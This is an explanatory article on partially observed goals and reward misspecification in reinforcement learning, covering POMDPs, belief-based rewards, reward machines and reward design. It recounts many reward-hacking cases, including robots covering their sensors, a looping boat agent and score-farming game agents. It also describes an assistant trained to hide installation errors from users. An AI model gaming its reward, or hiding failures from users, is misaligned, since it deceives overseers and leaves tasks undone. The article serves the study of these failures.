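# Partially observed goals: why designers write inadequate reward functions

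## What is a partially observed goal?

A partially observed goal is a goal about the state of the world that someone can check only through limited sensors, measurements or reports. For example, whether an office is clean depends on every floor, shelf and drawer, but a camera shows only part of one room. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The designer has difficulty writing the rule for that reward because it can use only what has been measured, and the goal usually concerns more than that.

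### Agents, rewards and states

The agent is the learning system. At each step it takes an action, the world changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that the reward function assigns to what happened. The agent's policy maps situations to actions, sometimes randomly. Running a policy produces a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …. The return is their discounted sum, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy with a high average return, J.

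The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent in an MDP may be uncertain about what an action will do, but it always knows the current state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe this agent as having perfect perception.

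Without that assumption, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after an action leads to a given state. Different states can now produce the same observation. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be nearly sure that it is in the northeast corner of a floor but not know whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh. Such an agent does best if it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states, and updates it after every action and observation.

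A teaching problem called *Crying Baby* is a minimal example. The baby is either hungry or sated, and the carer can feed it, sing to it or ignore it. The carer hears only crying or quiet. If the carer ignores the baby, it cries 80% of the time when hungry and 10% of the time when sated, and a sated baby has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step. If the carer starts with even odds and ignores the baby for one step, the chance that it is hungry rises to 55% before the carer hears anything. If the baby then cries, that chance rises to about 91%, and if it stays quiet, the chance falls to about 21%.

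The reward in this problem is −10 for every step on which the baby is hungry, with a further −5 for the effort of feeding. It depends on hunger, which the carer cannot perceive, rather than on crying. A textbook can define the reward this way because its author invented the states and can assign a number to each. Someone training a real machine carer would have to compute that −10 from something, and might have only a microphone. A rule that subtracted ten points for each step on which the microphone picked up crying would still make feeding worthwhile, but it would also make it worthwhile to cover the microphone with a blanket, if the machine could reach one.

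### The office-cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, treated this difficulty as a research problem. The paper described five problems that could lead to accidents with machine learning systems. One was reward hacking, behaviour that raises the reward while failing the designer's purpose. Partially observed goals came first in the paper's list of sources of reward hacking.

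They pointed out that most reinforcement learning assumes the agent experiences its reward directly, even when it observes only part of the rest of the world. This is reasonable in a video game, where the program that runs the game also keeps the score, or in a simulator, which stores the position of every speck of simulated dirt. Outside such settings, the task is often to change the actual state of the world, and the agent can check whether it has succeeded only through imperfect perception. The designer then has to reward an imperfect measure of success.

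The running example is a robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes or cover a mess with something opaque.

The true reward is the function that would score outcomes exactly as the designer wants, and usually nobody can write it down or compute it. The proxy reward is the function the designer gives the agent instead. Suppose the office holds ten messes and the proxy subtracts one point a minute for each mess in the robot's camera image. A policy that clears one mess a minute scores −9, then −8, and so on up to 0, for a total of −45 over ten minutes. A policy that switches the camera off scores 0. If the true reward subtracts a point a minute for each mess in the office, seen or unseen, cleaning still scores −45 but switching the camera off scores −100. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022)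 calls two reward functions hackable when they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as these two do with cleaning and switching the camera off. A reward misspecification is a difference between the proxy and the true reward that changes which behaviour scores best, as it does here.

Amodei and colleagues note that there is always a reward function over actions and observations that matches the true objective. They add that this function is often too hard to use in practice.

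Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built the closed-eyes robot as a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their agent moves around a small board and waters tomato plants by walking onto them. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward counts the plants that look watered. When the agent stands on one particular cell, a bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. A separate performance function, which the agent never receives, counts the plants that really are watered. Leike and colleagues take seriously the objection that this is unfair to the agent, which can't tell from the reward alone that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler. Both would earn the same reward, although only the sprinkler would water the plants.

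Nine years later, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of these boards. In the tomato world, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden count, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The result shows that the two scores can differ widely in an agent that nobody had trained on the task. It can't show that a model understood what the designer wanted and went against it, because the prompts described neither the purpose of the task nor the reward.

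### Six sources, and whether they are just mistakes

Amodei and colleagues list six ways in which reward hacking can arise.

- With a partially observed goal, the agent has no perfect measure of success, so the designer rewards a partial or imperfect one.
- In a complicated system, the chance that some bug offers a route to unearned reward grows with the complexity of the agent and its available strategies.
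- An abstract reward refers to a concept, which a neural network may have to learn, and unusual inputs can fool the network.
- Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target: a robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain.
- In a feedback loop, part of the objective amplifies itself, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular still.
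- Environmental embedding means that some physical device computes the reward, and an agent with enough reach can tamper with the device.

These sources overlap, and partial observation comes earlier in the causal chain than most of the others. It explains why a designer uses a proxy at all, whereas Goodhart's law describes what happens to the proxy once an agent optimises it hard. Explaining the bleach robot requires both. A designer with a reliable cleanliness meter would not reward bleach consumption. Environmental embedding is more independent, since an agent could interfere with the measuring device even if the measure were flawless.

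Amodei and colleagues suggest that it is more fruitful to see wrong objectives as the product of general causes, such as partially observed goals, than as individual mistakes that more careful designers would avoid. The cleaning robot supports this view fairly well. Suppose the designer added a penalty for closing its eyes. The robot could still hide dirt under something opaque, or keep away from people who might point out new kinds of mess. Each penalty blocks one way for the camera image to differ from the real state of the office, but many others remain. If wrong objectives do share a cause, work on that cause could help many designers at once.

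In 2016 the evidence for this was fairly thin. It included an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. The paper also acknowledged that in simple systems developers could often find such faults in testing and fix them without much harm. Many more cases have appeared since. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces them to the same cause: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. In one case, which involved no reinforcement learning, a model meant to find pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

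If reward hacking has a general cause, we would expect it to recur across teams and training methods, as it does. This recurrence is weaker evidence for partial observation in particular, because a survey of reward hacking combines failures from all sources. Some failures are simply mistakes. Amodei and colleagues mention a buffer overflow, a memory bug, in the code of a reward function, and they recommend careful engineering to prevent such bugs.

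### Who is missing what

The phrase "partially observed" does not specify the observer. The agent's sensors may be limited, the evaluator who judges its behaviour may have incomplete information, or the designer may not know enough about where the agent will work.

The cleaning robot's problem starts with its camera, which shows only part of the office. The robot's actions and its reward both depend on this partial image. A second camera in the ceiling, out of the robot's reach, would reduce the problem by showing more of the office.

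An evaluator can miss things that the agent observes. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They focus on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare samples of behaviour and a program infers a reward function from their preferences. They assume that the agent observes the full state and the human does not. In their example, an assistant runs commands to install graphics software on a user's machine, and the installation fails. The assistant can let the error message appear or redirect it to a place where the user will never read it. A user who takes the absence of errors as a good sign prefers the run with the hidden message, so training reinforces hiding errors. Giving the agent better sensors would not help, because it already observes the full state.

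A designer may also fail to anticipate what the robot will encounter. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to travel to a target and expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to tell the two apart and writes a reward function that favours speed and discourages driving on grass. When the robot is used, it encounters lava. The terrain detector's output is meaningless, so the reward becomes arbitrary and the robot may drive into the lava.

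Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the reward design problem as choosing a proxy reward that leads the robot to do well, by the true reward, in one particular model of the world, called the design environment. The robot is then used in the deployment environment. If the design environment has no lava, a proxy that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so Alice cannot tell them apart by testing the robot there. She could solve the reward design problem perfectly and still send out a robot whose reward function gives lava no sensible value.

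Real cases mix these gaps. The tomato world combines a misleading sensor with a designer who, as Leike and colleagues put it, did not plan for the bucket. Identifying which gaps caused a failure is still useful, because information that closes one can leave another open. A perfect lava detector would give Alice's robot the lava's exact location, but the reward function would still lack a penalty for driving into it.

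### Hard to measure in plain sight

A reward function can also fall short when everyone can see everything, and software is the clearest case. A reviewer can read every line that an AI coding agent writes and run the program repeatedly. Yet the Qwen Team (2026), which builds the Qwen language models, writes in *The Verification Horizon* that unit tests, the small programs that check whether code gives the expected results, cover "only a thin layer of intent". The people who want the software often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. The team trains coding agents on tasks from real changes to public software projects. In some of these tasks, the tests checked something unrelated to the written request or counted output as correct only if it reproduced the original programmer's typing errors. The designer can see all the code in such tasks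 but lacks a feature, a measurable quantity that a reward function can refer to, that corresponds to what the person asking for the change had in mind.

The time needed to evaluate a result has much the same effect. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, the designer of a cleaning robot might want to measure how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking over the result in detail. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designer settles for something like whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the shelves go unchecked even though someone could inspect them.

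Leaving a feature out of the reward can reverse the ranking of two plans, as Skalse and colleagues show with a house of three rooms. A robot can clean any of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though their true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. Roughly, omissions in this house are safe as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the proxy includes.

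A proxy that includes every room can still cause the same problem if it measures too coarsely. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy counts clean rooms. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 and cleaning the kitchen scores 1, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth only 2.5. If the kitchen were worth 2, the count would be safe again.

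This may not matter if the robot has time to clean the whole house. Under the proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic, cleaning all three rooms scores as well as cleaning the attic alone. The harm begins when an hour spent in the kitchen leaves one less hour for the attic. The amount of harm depends on how much the unmeasured rooms are worth, which can't be inferred from the proxy.

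## Can a reward computed from observations express the goal?

A reward that scores only the current observation usually can't express a goal about the state of the world. A reward that uses the whole history of actions and observations can, but computing it requires an accurate model of the world and of the sensors. The difficulty would therefore remain even if the designer included every room in the reward, counted rooms finely enough, and scored the camera image perfectly.

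### One image, many worlds

In *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want*, Alex Turner (2019) imagines a reward function that nobody could build. It takes a single image from the agent's camera and returns the rating a moral and intelligent person would give that image after long thought. This rules out a careless designer or a hurried evaluator as the cause of any failure. He also sets aside wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal.

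His first premise is that many states of the world produce the same image. A black image may come from a dark cupboard or a covered lens, and an image of people dying may come from a real disaster or a skilful forgery. If states s₁ and s₂ both give the observation o, the reward r(o) is the same in both, even if the true reward is 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₂. Someone who could grade whole histories of the universe would avoid this problem, because they could give 1 to every history that leads to a better world than the present one and 0 to the rest.

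The argument also depends on the agent being farsighted and capable. Such an agent compares all the sequences of observations it could bring about and picks the one with the highest total reward. If the reward counts the blue pixels in the image, an agent that can show itself a solid blue picture forever scores more by doing that than by looking at blue objects.

Whether a reward computed from observations can express the goal depends on the environment. If the agent can only get blue into the image by looking at blue objects, rewarding blue in the image produces the behaviour the designer expected. Turner concludes that alignment is a property of a reward function in an environment, and that it can't be determined from the reward function alone. The designer has to work out how the world responds to the agent, what options the agent has at the start, and how its learning algorithm affects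 the result.

A newsletter summary posted in the discussion under the essay gives a simpler case. A designer wants an agent to gather all the blue blocks in a room and rewards it for having blue in view. This might work very well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks. The same reward function won't work well for the same goal if the agent also has a paintbrush and blue paint.

In reply to a reader, Turner made the stronger claim that there might be no reward function of this kind whose best policy does good things. His example was rewards that add up a camera's colour values with fixed weights. He thought all of them, except the one that is always zero, would lead to doom if they guided AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. He offered no proof, and the claim covers a narrow class of rewards and an agent that nobody can build. The point about information in his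 first premise is much harder to dispute. It shows that r(o) must misjudge some states, but not that an agent in a given environment can exploit the misjudgement.

He acknowledges substantial limits to the argument. He thinks it still holds for a reward that reads the last n observations together, unless n is enormous, but that rich enough observations would probably ease the problem. The problem disappears when the agent observes the full state. For deterministic worlds with finitely many states, he relies on a theorem that some reward makes a desirable policy the only optimal one. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that grade whole sequences of observations, such as having people compare clips of an agent's behaviour.

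One reader suggested defining the reward on the agent's internal model of the world instead of on its camera image. The agent would predict the state of the world after each action, and the reward function would score the predicted states. The designer would no longer have to work out which sequences of observations lead to good outcomes. However, the designer would still have to identify good and bad states inside the model, and the model would have to be accurate.

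Turner asked whether this could ever produce an agent that maximises the amount of diamond in the world, since the model's category "diamond" would have to match ours cleanly. The reader agreed that an agent optimising without restraint would exploit even a slight mismatch at the edge of the category, but was still hopeful because researchers had made some progress on the similar problem of image classifiers being fooled by tiny changes to a picture. A category that recognised only stones of the classic diamond shape would keep the agent from building planets of pure carbon, but the world might still end up with a great deal of diamond.

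### Rewarding a belief

The theory of POMDPs has an exact version of the reader's proposal, and it is much older. Kaelbling and colleagues describe how to turn a POMDP into an ordinary MDP in which each state is a belief. A belief b gives every state s a probability b(s). After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

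Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Given the current belief, the rest of the agent's past adds no information about the state, so the beliefs have the Markov property that an MDP requires.

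The reward for a belief is the average of the true reward over the states the agent might be in:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a).

In the *Crying Baby* problem, a carer who puts the chance of hunger at 91% and ignores the baby would receive a reward ρ of −9.1, whether or not the baby is hungry. A policy that is optimal for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original POMDP. The belief is a function of past actions and observations, so ρ is too. A reward over actions and observations that matches the true objective therefore always exists.

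The result is compatible with the argument about camera images, because a belief can depend on everything the agent has done and observed since it started. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate beliefs with a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise. The robot's initial belief gives the three plain cells equal probability. After it tries to move east and finds itself in a plain cell, the probability that it is in the easternmost cell is 45%, and after another such move it is 74%. If a designer valued being in that cell at 1 and being elsewhere at 0, the belief reward would rise from 0.33 to 0.45 to 0.74, while any reward computed from the current view alone would stay constant because the view doesn't change.

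Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in good states. They reply that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world and of the observations, so the beliefs give the true probability of each state, and ρ is the agent's true expected reward.

### A robot with a mop and a camera

A small example shows how much that defence matters. An office contains a mess with probability 0.5. The true reward is 1 if the office ends up clean and 0 if it doesn't, minus 0.2 if the robot mops. Mopping always removes the mess. When the robot's eyes are open, its camera detects 90% of messes and gives no false positives. When its eyes are closed, the image shows no mess.

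Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for an image without a mess. The robot gets 1 for closing its eyes and 0.8 for mopping. Now suppose the reward is instead the probability that the office is clean. The robot learns nothing by closing its eyes, so the probability stays at 0.5, and mopping gets the higher reward, 0.8.

The table adds two plans and a column for a designer who is wrong about the camera. All rewards are averages and include the penalty for mopping.

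| What the robot does | Reward for seeing no mess | Reward for the probability that the office is clean | The same, with a wrong camera model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes its eyes and does nothing | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Looks, and mops only if it sees a mess | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mops without looking | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Looks and does nothing | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a correct camera model, the belief reward equals the true average for every plan. It also makes looking worthwhile, because the robot can avoid the penalty for mopping when it sees no mess. The reward for seeing no mess would rank the three other plans correctly if the robot couldn't close its eyes. Adding that option ranks the worst behaviour highest, just as adding a paintbrush did in the room with the blue blocks.

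This trick doesn't work on the belief reward because the robot can't raise its average belief by choosing what to look at. If it only looks, it sees no mess 55% of the time, and the probability that the office is clean rises to 0.91. The other 45% of the time it sees a mess, and the probability falls to 0. The average is still 0.5, and only mopping can change it.

Suppose the designer assumes that the camera is always open. An image without a mess then counts as evidence that the office is clean, even when the robot has closed its eyes. By Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the calculated probability that the office is clean is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.91. Closing its eyes again scores higher than every other plan, although the office is still clean only half the time. The error grows as the designer assumes a higher detection rate. If the designer had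 assumed a rate below 75%, mopping would have scored higher than closing its eyes, even with the mistaken assumption that the camera is always open.

Rewarding the belief therefore fixes the proxy only if the sensor model is correct, including how the agent's actions affect the sensor. The observation function O(s′, a, o) takes the action as an argument, but the designer in this example specified it as if closing the eyes had no effect on what the agent observes. A designer would have to model every action that affects what the camera shows, and there are many of these for an agent with paint, blankets and a free hand.

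### Why designers rarely use it

To construct an equivalent reward from observations, the designer needs the true reward for every state, the transition probabilities and a starting belief, as well as a correct sensor model. The proof that such a reward exists assumes all of these are given, so it doesn't help a designer who can't write down what counts as a clean office.

The number of states is another obstacle. An office with 30 places that may each be clean or dirty has more than a billion states, and the belief assigns a probability to each. The robot also needs the belief as an input, or enough memory to reconstruct it. Otherwise the same image and action could earn different rewards because of something that happened an hour earlier, and a policy whose only input is the image couldn't adapt to the difference.

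Finding the best policy is harder still, because beliefs vary continuously. Kaelbling and colleagues use policy trees, each of which specifies an action and then, for each observation that might follow, another tree to continue with. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 trees of two steps, 128 of three steps, and more than two billion of five steps. Their method discards trees that are never the best choice. Usually few remain, but in principle all of them could. *Reinforcement Learning Using Approximate Belief States* gives the general result that finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-hard in the number of states, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory polynomial in the problem's size. Approximations can still work well, but an approximate belief brings back the risk of rewarding the agent for being wrong.

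### Goals defined on what the designer sees

A designer might avoid the hidden state by defining the goal on observations. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows when this works. The hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories of observations and actions, and over gambles between those histories.

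Four standard axioms of rational choice let us give each history h a utility u(h). The reward for each new step t is then the increase in utility it brings, u(h followed by t) − u(h). But this reward may depend on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The belief reward has the same problem.

For a reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. Roughly, putting the same step before two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold exactly when there is a reward r and a discount γ between 0 and 1 such that u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t is a step, h is the future that follows it, and u gives the value of a sequence of steps.

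The mopping robot example violates the fifth axiom. When the robot's image shows no mess and its eyes are open, the designer prefers it to leave the floor alone, which is worth 0.91 against 0.8 for mopping. If the robot closed its eyes one step earlier, leaving the floor alone is worth only 0.5, and the designer prefers mopping. Because the preference depends on the earlier step, no reward for single observations and actions of the robot can express it. This confirms the argument about camera images for one simple goal, without assuming a superhuman agent.

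The theorem also covers the goals of a designer whose observations differ from the agent's, which Bowling and colleagues call objective goals. The designer sends the agent a reward computed from a separate stream of observations, which may contain more than the agent's. If that stream includes whether the robot's eyes are open at every step, a reward for single steps can give 0.5 to an empty image with closed eyes and 0.91 to one with open eyes. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same kind of repair for a different goal that breaks the fifth axiom, one that penalises variation in the total reward.

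The word "objective" can mislead here, because the designer's preferences are still defined over what the designer observes. If neither the designer nor the robot can see behind a cabinet, two offices that differ only there produce the same history, so the theory can't represent the goal of a designer who cares about the dirt behind it. The theorem establishes when a reward can express preferences over observations, but not whether those preferences match the designer's preferences about the world.

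### Reward machines and unreliable labels

A reward machine provides just the small amount of memory that many tasks need. It is a reward function written as a finite-state automaton, which is a set of states with transitions between them. Events in the world trigger the transitions, and some transitions give a reward. For a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office, one state means "no coffee yet" and another means "has coffee". Arriving at the office earns a reward of 1 only from the second state. The robot's position and the machine's state together determine this reward, which position alone couldn't do.

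A labelling function is a program that reports which events have occurred, and much of the work on reward machines assumes that it never errs. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) describes a ten-cell workspace where it does. Faulty perception reports coffee in two cells and an office in three, although there is only one of each, and it reports an obstacle where the coffee is. The robot is rewarded for carrying coffee from the real coffee cell to the real office, but no reward machine built on the faulty labels can reproduce that reward, because the labels don't identify the right cells.

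Their algorithm keeps a probability for each label in each cell and updates it with Bayes' rule as the robot explores. When the probabilities have changed enough, it discards the machine it has learned and starts again. Verginis and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually finds an equivalent machine and a policy that completes the task. They assume that the estimated labels at some point become more likely to be right than wrong, and that the robot explores for long enough in each episode.

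Later methods track the probability of each state of the reward machine. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the coffee robot a detector that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Because only 2 of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine, when the detector fires, the probability is only about 65% for "has coffee" and 35% for "no coffee yet". The reward at each step is the change in the probability of success minus the change in the probability of failure. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the system's final belief that the robot has succeeded.

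In tests on small office maps, robots trained this way did about as well as robots with a correct, handwritten machine when the detector for the first event had a confidence of 0.9. At 0.8, they did worse on the hardest task. A method that treated the detector's output as correct did much worse under noise. With detectors at 0.8, the new method performed well on sequences of up to three places, but its performance began to fall at four and collapsed at five, because runs without a detection error became rare. Parac and colleagues also assume that the robot always learns for certain whether a run has ended in success, for instance from a human supervisor, which is a strong assumption when the goal is hard to observe.

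The belief can be wrong even when the probability assigned to each detection is accurate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give the example of a mining robot that can't tell gold from iron pyrite. It digs in a cell to which it gives a 30% chance of holding gold. If it digs there again and treats the second dig as independent evidence, its belief that it has obtained gold rises to 51%, and after k digs to 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The true probability stays at 30%, because the cell either holds gold or doesn't. After ten digs, the calculated belief would be about 97%. A reward computed from it would more than triple the value of a trip to the depot, although the robot would be no more likely to have gold.

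Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour in trained agents. One had to check three chores in a kitchen before leaving the house, but it often stayed in the foyer and never entered the kitchen. Each chore had a small chance of being done already, and the agent counted that chance again at every step until it believed all the chores were finished. Another agent had only a forward-facing camera and often reversed through a red light. Its method recorded a definite yes or no for each event, so it couldn't represent the possibility that the light had been red.

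These agents received the true reward during training, so their false beliefs led them to act wrongly but did not directly earn them reward. If the reward had been computed from their beliefs, they would have been rewarded for waiting in the foyer. Li and colleagues prove that such a task is equivalent to a POMDP whose states pair the state of the world with the state of the machine. Their best method trains a network to predict the machine's state from the full history, so it can learn which pieces of evidence repeat the same information. This method performed nearly as well as an agent with perfect labels, but its training data included the machine's true state at every step of 2,000 episodes.

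*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for such labels. A language model writes the reward machine from a description of the task, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, reports the events. The machine can include physical facts, for example that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so that a false report of an open drawer doesn't complete the task. The belief still depends on how often the vision-language model reports events that didn't happen and misses ones that did. The researchers estimate these rates by comparing its reports with correct labels on a sample of recorded runs. The rates may be quite different for images unlike those in the sample.

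## What must a designer assume about the deployment environment?

A designer has to make assumptions about which situations the agent will meet, what its sensors will register there, what it will be able to do, what the reward can safely leave out, and how the agent will respond. Few of these assumptions appear in the reward function. For example, a reward of ten points for each target a boat hits is written the same way whether or not the targets reappear.

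### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, stated the designer's task as an optimisation problem. They separated the reward that an agent learns from and a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history h. For an agent A and a probability distribution P over environments, the best reward function is

r_best = arg max_r E[F(h)].

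The average is over environments drawn from P and the histories that A produces in them while learning from r. The best reward therefore depends on the agent and the environments as well as on F, and it may differ from F.

They tested this on a small grid with two boxes. A closed box always contained food, but the agent had to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. When the reward depended only on whether the agent had just eaten, the agent mostly waited beside one box for it to close again. The best of the 54,000 reward functions they tried also favoured opening boxes, so the agent ran between the two and ate more. This result depended on how quickly boxes closed, which the researchers had chosen for the purpose. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step, so the average wait was ten steps, slightly longer than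 the average walk to the other box. In a larger grid, staying put could have produced more food. Under some of the other reward functions, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

Singh and colleagues considered a limited agent that learns faster with some help from the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the structure but treated the designer as fallible instead. Their reward design problem has four parts.

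- The true reward, r*. The designer must recognise good results well enough to choose by them.
- A world model, M̃, which is an MDP without its reward function. The designer believes that the agent will run in this world, and so assumes which situations will occur and which actions will be open to the agent.
- A set of possible proxy rewards, R̃, such as all the weightings of a few features. The designer assumes that each feature stands for the right thing, that its link to the goal will last, and that whatever the features leave out is harmless.
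- An agent model, π(ξ | r̃, M̃), which gives the probability that the agent follows trajectory ξ if it receives the proxy r̃ in M̃. Here the designer assumes what behaviour the reward will produce.

The designer chooses r̃ by how well the predicted trajectories score under r*, and this calculation does not use the actual deployment environment.

### The boat race

Alice's robot, which encountered lava that its designer had not foreseen, is an invented example of a wrong world model. A real example came from a video game whose contents the designers could have inspected at any time.

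In 2016 OpenAI was training agents on a collection of games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets laid out along the route, not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), the team assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

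The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each circle to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The score would have been a reasonable proxy on a course where a boat had to keep moving forward to find more targets. On this course the targets reappeared, three of them were close enough together for the boat to hit them all by circling, and the fires and collisions did the agent too little harm to matter. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had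 been elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon, and they conclude that a designer has to examine the reward and the environment together. The same is true of the reward for blue blocks, whose effect depended on whether the agent had paint.

A small model of the race, from the *AI Safety Gridworlds* suite, makes the fault easy to calculate. The agent moves around a ring of eight cells, four of which carry arrows pointing clockwise. Every step gives a reward of −1, and entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow adds 3. A full lap takes eight steps and passes four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4. An agent that spends eight steps moving on and off a single arrow cell enters it four times and also earns 4, without making any progress. A small extra penalty for moving backwards would break the tie, but the designer would first have to notice the problem. *Traversing the solution space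 of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on this board with only the visible reward discovers the exploit by itself.

### What the measurements stand for

Even when the designer knows the layout, they may be wrong about what a feature means. Dharna and colleagues describe researchers who trained teams of agents to fight together in battles from the computer game StarCraft II. The researchers rewarded damage, measured as the enemy's loss of hit points or shield points. Losing a shield point brings an enemy closer to defeat if the enemy can't get it back, but units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. The agents learned to spare these units, let their shields recover and then attack again, because a destroyed unit could provide no more reward.

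A feature may also have the right meaning but lose its connection with the goal. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player has to bring an amulet up from the bottom of the dungeon. Agents succeed so rarely that rewarding success alone gives them nothing to learn from, so designers commonly reward the game's score, which rises when a player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Score and progress probably rise together in ordinary play because someone who is trying to win will usually collect points along the way. Training for score alone removed that reason for the correlation, since the agents were not rewarded for winning.

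Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which moving to a new environment, rather than training, breaks the correlation. In their design environment, two sensors always give matching readings of which cells are targets and which are grass, so the agent behaves the same whichever sensor the designer puts the weight on. The test environment contains cells that register as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. If the designer happened to choose the sensor that registers a target, the agent drives to the wrong cells, which the designer could not have predicted from its behaviour in the design environment.

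A designer who leaves something out of the reward assumes that the agent will not damage it on the way to a high score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it, examines the result and revises the reward. In a simulator of assistive robots, one resulting policy scratched a simulated patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on a separate score for human preferences, but the main reward evidently didn't count the force heavily enough to rule it out.

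### When the user and the agent have different models

A designer may also be wrong about what the agent can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, define misspecification in a way that accounts for this error. The user has one model of the task, Dᴴ, and the agent acts in another, Dᴿ. Both contain the same states, but the actions and their effects may differ.

The user first has expectations about how often the agent should visit certain states. Keeping off a flower bed means visiting it with frequency zero, and reaching a door means visiting it with a frequency above zero. The user then chooses a reward function R. Mechergui and Sreedharan call R human-sufficient if every policy the user thinks the agent might choose would meet, in Dᴴ, all the expectations. They call R misspecified if any policy that is optimal for R in Dᴿ breaks an expectation.

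This definition compares behaviour with expectations, and it does not require a true reward against which to judge the proxy. It also covers a user who reasons perfectly from a mistaken model. The reward can fail because the user is wrong about the task, which policy the agent will choose, or what a given policy would lead to.

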